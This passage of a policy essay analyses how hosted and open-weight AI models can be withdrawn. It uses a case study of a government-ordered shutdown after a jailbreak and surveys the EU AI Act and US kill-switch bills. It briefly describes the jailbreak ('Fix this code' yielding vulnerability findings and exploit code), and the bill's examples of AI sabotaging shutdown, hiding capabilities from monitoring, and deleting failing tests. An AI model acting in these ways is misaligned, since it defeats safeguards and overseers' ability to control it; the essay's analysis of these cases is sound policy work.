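It is less certain how often the curse matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) agrees with the theory but argues that institutions often limit the curse. For example, a chemist can send a risky drug candidate on for testing because many later stages exist to catch side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. That seems right for published weights,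 since an optimistic host can offer the model to users without anything like a drug trial.

Distrust can also keep a careful operator from withdrawing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a race to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, if a developer believes its safety work is better than its rival's, then the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to race. A host could similarly reason that its filters are the best available, and that its customers would move to someone careless if it withdrew.

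### Promises, announcements and liability

Operators could sign a contract to withdraw that takes effect only once all 100 have signed. In the second game, an operator loses nothing by signing if somebody else refuses, and nobody gains by restarting after everyone has stopped. Signing is also worthwhile in the first game, since one refusal leaves everybody with nothing. But in that game, each operator can gain 9 by secretly restarting its servers once the contract takes effect, so someone has to inspect them.

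Requiring every signature gives each operator a veto. If 80 signatures were enough, each signer in the first game would get 70 and each non-signer 80, so operators would wait for others to sign. In the second game, a withdrawal by 80 operators would be useless.

AI developers have come closest to this with conditional offers to pause development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. He contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. That fits the second game, but the labs would also have ignored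 the letter if they were in the first game, or if they thought the danger was small.

Operators who have made conditional promises to stop a dangerous model might still wait for each other because nobody knows when to act. A trusted body could solve this by announcing when to stop. In the second game, the announcement would work if every operator expected the others to act on it. It would also prevent the unilateralist's curse if operators followed the body's judgment instead of their own. In the first game, it would change nothing without a penalty. No such body exists yet for the most dangerous models. According to Felstead, Anthropic's essay acknowledged that no institution has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

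Liability deals with harm to outsiders by making each operator pay for all the harm its own copies do. Each operator would then weigh that harm against its profits, without needing to trust anyone. This would work well in the first game, where one operator's copies do 100 of harm and bring in 10 of profit. It works less well if the harm is rare and enormous. A host with assets of 1 million dollars can pay only 0.1% of a billion-dollar loss, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the first million. If several hosts ran identical weights, victims would also have to prove which host's copy the criminal had used. Courts could probably make large cloud providers pay, but not someone with a leaked copy and no assets.

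### Coordinated pausing and its antitrust problem

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett combined several of these remedies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out the five steps of their scheme:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar ones.
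3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme is meant for developers, but pausing deployment is close to a withdrawal, and hosts could adopt the same steps. Alaga and Schuett propose four versions, and Felstead assesses each under US antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade.

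| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk in Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them when a model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still present |
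| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The voluntary version in the table is legally safe because it lacks the commitment that would make each operator confident that the others would withdraw. In both games, operators following the voluntary version would probably not withdraw.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without doing so. Hosts that sell access to the same model are direct competitors, and a joint promise to stop selling it could look like an agreement to limit output. Danger to the public may be no defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. Felstead thinks a court might be more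 lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out, with triple damages at stake. He also notes that a pause works because of notification duties, verification and consequences for cheating, and that these features would prove an agreement existed.

A developer might avoid some of this legal risk by requiring each host, in a separate contract, to stop serving the model, as Moonshot could with K3's large hosts. The law usually treats an agreement between a supplier and a customer more leniently than one between rivals, though a court could still object if the hosts had arranged the terms among themselves.

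Antitrust worries also hinder milder cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their own lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason companies don't collaborate more. A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would let companies share information and make agreements solely to reduce certain AI security risks. Those risks include backdoors and manipulated data, so the bill would probably let hosts agree to stop serving a model found to have a backdoor.

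The dispute became more heated in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

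Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance, and they cite the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

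The remedy for the second game is for operators to reassure each other by saying publicly that they will stop if the others do. Whatever the courts decide, the suit now gives their lawyers reason to advise against such statements.

A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for one, and its headline indicates that the administration saw the request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says how it views a particular plan. Such letters would suit a withdrawal plan that hosts drew up before any emergency, but would be less useful to hosts that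 had to agree on one within days.

A legal order avoids the antitrust problem and can carry the penalty that the first game needs. It also makes operators depend on a government being right about the danger.

### Following a false alarm together

Suppose a body tests models for danger, detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If 100 operators each ran equally good tests independently, an average of ten would withdraw a harmless model, and its customers could use the other 90. If all the operators follow the one body, a harmless model has a 10% chance of being withdrawn everywhere, and hospitals, programmers and everyone else who relied on it would lose it at the same time.

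The same arrangement makes a full withdrawal possible. If 100 operators test a dangerous model separately, the chance that they all recognise it as dangerous is about 0.003%, compared with 90% if they all obey one body.

Whether operators should obey depends on what share of the alarms are true. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the body would correctly condemn nine and wrongly condemn 99, so only about 8% of its alarms would be true. In the second game, an operator should comply only if there is at least a 10% chance that the danger is real, even if it is certain that everyone else will comply, so it should ignore the alarm. If the body halved its false alarms, about 15% would be true and operators should comply. But if each shutdown also imposed a loss of 40 on customers, an alarm would have to be at least 50% likely to be true, so the body could wrongly condemn no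 more than about 0.9% of harmless models.

A false alarm also makes the next withdrawal harder. If it reduced each operator's confidence that any other operator would act on a later warning from 99% to 95%, the chance that the other 99 would all act would fall from 37% to 0.6%, and operators in the second game would stop responding.

Giving one party the decision removes the unilateralist's curse but does not protect against that party's mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that lets the tallest person decide, which removes the group's bias but leaves everybody subject to that person's errors. Requiring two of three evaluators to agree would work much better. If each had the same error rates as the body in the example, and their errors were independent, they would detect about 97% of dangerous models and wrongly condemn about 3% of harmless ones. The improvement would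 be much smaller if the evaluators used the same tests.

Someone could also raise a false alarm deliberately. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If companies that sell hosted models controlled the body, they could use it to remove a free competitor, and a hold-out would then be doing the public a service. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on history to defend people who act alone, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would seem to have violated it by leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. But they reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than the ones who did damage.

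Operators could limit the damage from a mistake by stopping their servers but keeping the files, so that they could restart if the alarm proved false. They would lose far less than 10 from a shutdown of a few days, and they would need less confidence in each other to try it. However, every operator could still restart in secret, so this works better in the second game, where nobody gains by cheating, than in the first.

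## Withdrawing a hosted model from several clouds: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer, three days after launching it. The company was obeying a US government order that it considered a mistake, and it restored access in less than three weeks. This case is the best evidence so far of how a developer can withdraw a hosted model that several clouds sell.

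### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In early use this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. At launch Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, mainly those in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security holes in important software.

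Fable 5 went on sale in many places at once. Microsoft offered it in Foundry, its platform for business customers, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list it from 9 June. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sold it through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). GitHub began adding it to Copilot, its coding assistant, and gateways such as Vercel and Netlify relayed their customers' requests to it.

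### How an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The Commerce Department used export controls and told the company in a letter that it now needed a licence to give foreigners access. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over a network counts as an export, which is the subject of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

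Commerce had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or network address suggests where a customer is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic therefore withdrew the model from all customers.

An operator can sort its customers only by what it already knows about them. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could make a later order much less disruptive, but companies would have to collect sensitive information from all their customers to prepare for an order that might never come.

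### How quickly each service stopped

The operators' own notices are the best evidence of timing. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's. The other notices in the table come from GitHub (2026), Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) and Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*. Pulsetic gives no time zone, but a second tracking site lists Anthropic's notice in the same time zone as AWS's notice, whose times Pingoru gives in UTC.

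| Service | Time of notice (US Eastern) | Time since the order | What the operator told customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | 8:50 pm, 12 June | 3 hours 29 minutes | It had suspended access to both models |
| Amazon Bedrock | 9:26 pm, 12 June | 4 hours 5 minutes | Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June, no hour given | Unknown | Fable 5 was unavailable in every Copilot product |
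| Netlify's gateway | 4:25 am, 13 June | 11 hours 4 minutes | Requests to Fable 5 were failing |
| Vercel's gateway | No date given | Unknown | Fable 5 was unavailable, and Vercel did not know if or when it would return |

A notice can go up before or after the shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. That fits the notices and would mean most of the work took less than five hours.

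AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, so Anthropic apparently could not, or at least did not, switch off the model on Bedrock by itself. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's. The request covered every region, which mattered because Bedrock was selling the model from both Virginia and Stockholm, as Channy (2026) had announced on AWS's blog.

GitHub's product was more complicated, because Copilot users could choose Fable 5 in ten places, including several code editors, a phone app and GitHub's website. GitHub could still stop it centrally, without waiting for millions of programmers to install an update, because the model ran on servers and not on users' machines.

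Netlify took 11 hours to post its notice, but requests were already failing by then because Anthropic had suspended the model. Once Anthropic and the clouds had stopped serving Fable 5, a gateway had no other host to switch to, whereas with Kimi K3 it would. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back, so counting open incidents was not a reliable way to track the withdrawal.

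There is less evidence about Google and Microsoft. Google Cloud's release notes record the launch but neither the suspension nor the model's return, and Microsoft's launch post has no note about the suspension. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so the model must have been off on all three. It isn't clear whether Google and Microsoft took minutes or hours to stop it.

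None of these sources describes a route to Fable 5 that stayed open. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a monitor that tested Anthropic's API and the gateway OpenRouter every five minutes, still found the model offline around 20 June. That is good evidence about those two routes, but an outside monitor could not test private access inside the clouds.

### What customers used instead

Software that called Fable 5 by name stopped working until someone changed the name. Requests from Netlify's customers, for example, failed instead of going to another model. The change was easy to make because Anthropic's other models were still running. AWS pointed customers to Opus 4.8, and GitHub listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as alternatives. The day after the shutdown, Willison (2026) used Opus 4.8 for a programming problem because the government had banned Fable.

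These alternatives made the withdrawal cheaper for Anthropic and the clouds, which lost sales of one model but could keep many of the customers by selling them another. Microsoft expanded its Claude business while Fable 5 was still off, making Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

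The clouds also had no reason to worry that a competitor would keep selling Fable 5, because no cloud could lawfully offer it without Anthropic. In the games of the previous section, an operator that refused to withdraw could take the customers of everyone who did. A cloud that withdrew Fable 5 could still lose customers to other models, but not to another seller of Fable 5.

### The return

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that listed organisations could use it again without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. About 100 organisations regained access, according to the reports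 cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Mythos 5 returned before the safer version because it had a small number of known users, so the government could list who was allowed to have it. It could not do this for the general public. The list also removed the nationality problem, because Anthropic only had to check which organisation a user belonged to.

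Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported that Lutnick did so after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. By the company's own measurements, the classifier blocked the technique that had caused the trouble in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

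Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and at least some intermediaries restored it the same day. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), dated 1 July and published by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, confirmed that the model was working on Bedrock again. GitHub also announced on X that day that it had re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot, according to a copy of the post in TraeAI (2026).

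### The dispute over the evidence

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which was both selling and testing Fable 5, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, found that the technique came down to the words "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). She thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

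Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. Fortune (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another matter, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The administration and Anthropic describe the next day differently. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune (2026) reported this alongside Anthropic's statement that officials had not identified specific concerns. According to Digital Today, the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings, and the administration considered the evidence sufficient. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that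 a demonstration it had reviewed showed only minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic then gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models to test whether the jailbreak had given anyone something they could not get elsewhere. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models, could write the same exploit demonstration.

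The company had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it because the models named in the claim were publicly available. The claim is strong evidence that the particular outputs in the report posed little additional danger.

It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. Fable 5's classifiers limited the use of a model that Anthropic said had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. A government could reasonably worry more about what people might get from the model next than about what they had already got. Anthropic's launch post gave some support to this worry. It reported that the UK AI Security Institute, after only brief testing, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

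On the other side, nobody had completed a universal jailbreak despite thousands of hours of testing by several organisations. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a gap would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good objection to the standard Anthropic believed the government was using, because if almost every model would fail a test, we learn very little about a particular model when it fails.

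The government has said less about its reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He gave no results in the exchange that S&P Global (2026) reported, but said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of Commerce, does such assessments. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a shutdown, but the account is Anthropic's paraphrase of an agency it had just spent two weeks negotiating with.

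Personal relations may have mattered too. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the bluntness of the order partly to personality differences. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might settle the matter. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about the model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

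### Withdrawing a model and withdrawing a capability

Anthropic's test shows why a complete withdrawal can prevent very little harm. Suppose 1,000 attackers want to find software flaws like the ones in Amazon's report, and 950 of them would switch to another model that finds the same flaws. Withdrawing every copy of Fable 5 would then stop at most 5% of the harm. If the expected harm was $200 million, the withdrawal would be worth at most $10 million.

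Withdrawal is worth more against attacks that only the withdrawn model can help with. If none of the 1,000 attackers had a substitute, the same withdrawal could be worth the full 200 million. So the value of the June shutdown depended mainly on whether attackers could have widened the jailbreak to reach abilities that other models lacked. Residual capacity, which was apparently zero, doesn't measure this.

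The government's choice of models didn't fit either aim very well. Mythos 5's users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Commerce restricted Mythos 5 anyway but left out Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic considered comparable to Mythos 5 or somewhat weaker in most cases. Cisco, the security firm Dragos and other members of Project Glasswing kept using Mythos Preview during the shutdown, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations.

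Leaving out Mythos Preview probably did more good than harm, because vetted defenders kept a tool for finding security holes. It did not fully replace the newer models, whose loss Axios reported had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Still, the government would have had to include Mythos Preview to remove a dangerous ability from circulation, and it could have left Mythos 5 alone if it was worried only about the jailbreak.

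A government that wanted to withdraw the ability Amazon demonstrated would also have had to withdraw at least the eight other models that Anthropic named, which came from three companies. One of them was Kimi K2.7, whose weights were already on other people's machines. Withdrawing a model becomes much less useful as other developers catch up.

Anthropic's eventual remedy removed one behaviour and left the model in service. This was possible because requests to Fable 5 had to pass through its classifiers, even when they came through a cloud. Operators of an open-weight model could leave out a new classifier. For a hosted model, a targeted fix is often better than withdrawal, provided there is time to make it. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to get from the order to the lifting of the controls, which would be far too long if criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals.

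### Why the shutdown was quick

Only Anthropic and its contracted clouds had the model's files. Anthropic and three large cloud companies had to stop serving it. If each of the four independently had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all would comply was 96%. The same assumption gives 83% for Kimi K3's 19 hosts on OpenRouter. The real chance for Fable 5 was probably higher than 96%, because all four were large American companies with much to lose by defying their own government.

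Anthropic could also see much of what its customers were doing. It required all Fable 5 traffic, including traffic through other companies' services, to be kept for 30 days, and GitHub told its customers that Anthropic would hold their prompts and outputs. Anthropic could use records like these to check whether requests had stopped, but Moonshot has no such records for private copies of K3.

Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually and had left it off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to enable it. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them had probably never used it. Withdrawing it after a year would be harder, even if operators could shut it off just as fast. By then some companies would have tested their products only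 with Fable 5, and their customers might include hospitals or power companies that could not safely switch models in an evening. They would have good reasons to ask for exemptions or more time.

Even a new model with very few users can be impossible to withdraw once its weights are public. The government needed to send only one letter to withdraw Fable 5, because the company that received it could get the other operators to stop offering the model.

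## Who can legally order a withdrawal, and whom the order reaches

The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 went to its developer, and most other laws and bills on withdrawing AI models also apply mainly to developers. Independent hosts that run downloaded copies may have no legal duty to obey such an order.

### The European Union's power over providers

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply, so these requests are close to orders. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according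 to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to a withdrawal or recall, which is a harsher remedy. A court would probably still expect the Commission to show that milder measures were not enough, since EU law generally requires proportionality.

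The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Commission's first choice and formal powers as a fallback. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to remove a model yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but left Article 93 unchanged. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to meet their obligations, so the Commission may have little to enforce yet against older open-weight models.

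### What recalling a file would mean

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definitions of both remedies. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal in the Act's sense therefore only cuts off new supply, and ending people's ability to run a model would take a recall.

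Both definitions apply to AI systems, but Article 93 applies to models. A model is a set of weights, while a system is finished software, such as a chatbot built on those weights. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because the provider can stop its own servers and have its contracted cloud providers stop theirs.

It matters much more for a model like Kimi K3. A host that sent its files back to Moonshot could keep a copy, and only the host can disable that copy or take it out of service. But because the definition covers measures "aiming to" achieve these results, Moonshot might comply by deleting its download page, telling its contracted hosts to stop and publicly asking everyone else to do the same. If most of the other hosts ignored the request, the recall could be legally complete while much of the model's capacity kept running.

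A stricter reading would require the provider to stop the copies from running. No provider of open weights could do that, so the Commission would in effect be fining companies for publishing their models. Courts seem more likely to uphold the looser reading.

The Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But Article 93 mentions only providers, and a cloud company that serves someone else's unmodified model normally isn't one. Under Article 79, national authorities can also order the suppliers and professional users of a risky AI system to withdraw or recall it. They could use this power against a European host, but they would have to act on each system separately.

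### American export controls

The United States had no law designed for withdrawing a model in June 2026, so the Commerce Department used export controls. Its authority over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require licences to send sensitive technology abroad or release it to foreigners inside the country. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the letter to Anthropic but does not identify the provision it relied on. Under export law, Commerce does not have to show that a model has already hurt anyone.

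Export controls are a poor way to withdraw published weights. The export regulations generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can already obtain and freely pass on. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule on the weights of powerful models also exempted open-weight models, and the department dropped the rule that May. Even if an export control applied, it would restrict access by foreigners, so an American company could keep running its own copy for American users. Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

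The administration's newer framework for testing models before release doesn't fill this gap. Companies submit closed models to the government voluntarily, and according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. The article also reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Officials have discussed other measures against Chinese models, such as trade restrictions.

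Another federal policy could make a voluntary withdrawal harder. A national security memorandum from June 2026, quoted by Just Security, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model might therefore need permission to switch off the military's copies. The policy makes sense for a system soldiers rely on during an operation, but the government could use it to keep running a model after other operators have stopped.

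### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. Companies that offer such a system to others would have to be able to stop it, suspend particular accounts and cut off all users.

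The Secretary could give an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

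The last kind is very broad. It would arguably cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. But the jailbreak that led to the June shutdown probably would not have counted, because the model was doing what a user asked and nobody had shown serious damage.

A company under an order would have to preserve the weights, which would let it restart the model if the order proved mistaken. It would also have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable" and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through audits, inspections or usage data, which is a better check than a developer has on a cloud's token counts. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force, and the request would fail if the Secretary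 did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

The bill covers hosts as well as developers. A host qualifies if it sells access to the system and, together with its affiliates, earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous calendar year. This test excludes many operators. For all 19 of K3's hosts on OpenRouter to qualify, they would have had to earn at least 9.5 billion dollars from it in total. A bank that runs a model only for its own staff is not covered. On a literal reading, the bill also doesn't cover any model in its first calendar year. Fable 5 had no revenue in 2025, so the Secretary could not have ordered Anthropic to shut it down in June 2026 unless regulators treated all of Claude as a single technology. The department could correct this in its required annual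 update of the definitions.

It is unclear what the bill would require of a developer that publishes its weights. If the developer must be able to shut down only its own servers, the duty is easy to meet. If it must be able to shut down the model everywhere, publishing the weights would be illegal for any company the bill covers. The bill mentions how a company makes its weights available only as one factor the department must consider when it updates the definitions.

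California's legislature faced the same problem with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Its final text required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of copies and modified versions they controlled. Developers could meet that duty, but it did not cover downloaded copies. SB 1047 would also have required the owners of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which major customers trained or ran models. The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent requirement for cloud providers that only rent out machines.

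Lieu's argument for the bill is mostly about hosted models. In an August CNBC interview, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) reproduced in part, he called the bill urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. He and Moran had introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill might not have applied to that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it began during a structured test with an unreleased model, and the bill doesn't cover structured tests or unreleased models.

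### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those a developer uses only internally. Regulators could raise this threshold but not lower it, so the power would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing.

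The Secretary could act before anyone was hurt if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in property damage. The model would have to contribute by helping with weapons, by committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight or by evading control.

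A court would have to decide whether a model's help with a weapon counts under the bill when other public models give the same help, the question that divided Anthropic and the government in June. Help counts only if it is "not publicly available", which suggests that a company could defend its model by pointing to those other models. But the bill separately excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that other AI models do not count as public sources.

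An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A cloud provider that serves the model under contract would almost certainly have to stop once it knew of the order. An independent host that downloaded the weights months earlier probably would not have to, because it isn't acting with the developer.

Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order under the bill would also apply to compressed, retrained or merged versions of the model, and to new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would not bind a third party who had posted a compressed version of an open-weight model before the order, so the copy could stay online. The developer would have to take down its own download page, because the bill counts making a model available for copying as deployment.

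Emergency orders would also expire, a provisional order after at most 45 days and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it. The limits would prevent a forgotten order from binding developers indefinitely, but keeping a permanently dangerous model out of use would require about four renewals a year.

The table shows whom each power would bind directly.

| Party | EU Article 93 | US export controls | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
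|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Yes, for controlled exports | Yes, above the revenue threshold | Yes, above the computing threshold |
| Contracted cloud | No | Yes, for its own controlled exports | Only above the revenue threshold | Yes, once it knows of the order |
| Independent host of published weights | No | Probably not | Only above the revenue threshold | Probably not |
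| Private self-hoster | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |

Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted to pass it before the current Congress ended. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its emergency powers could still change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

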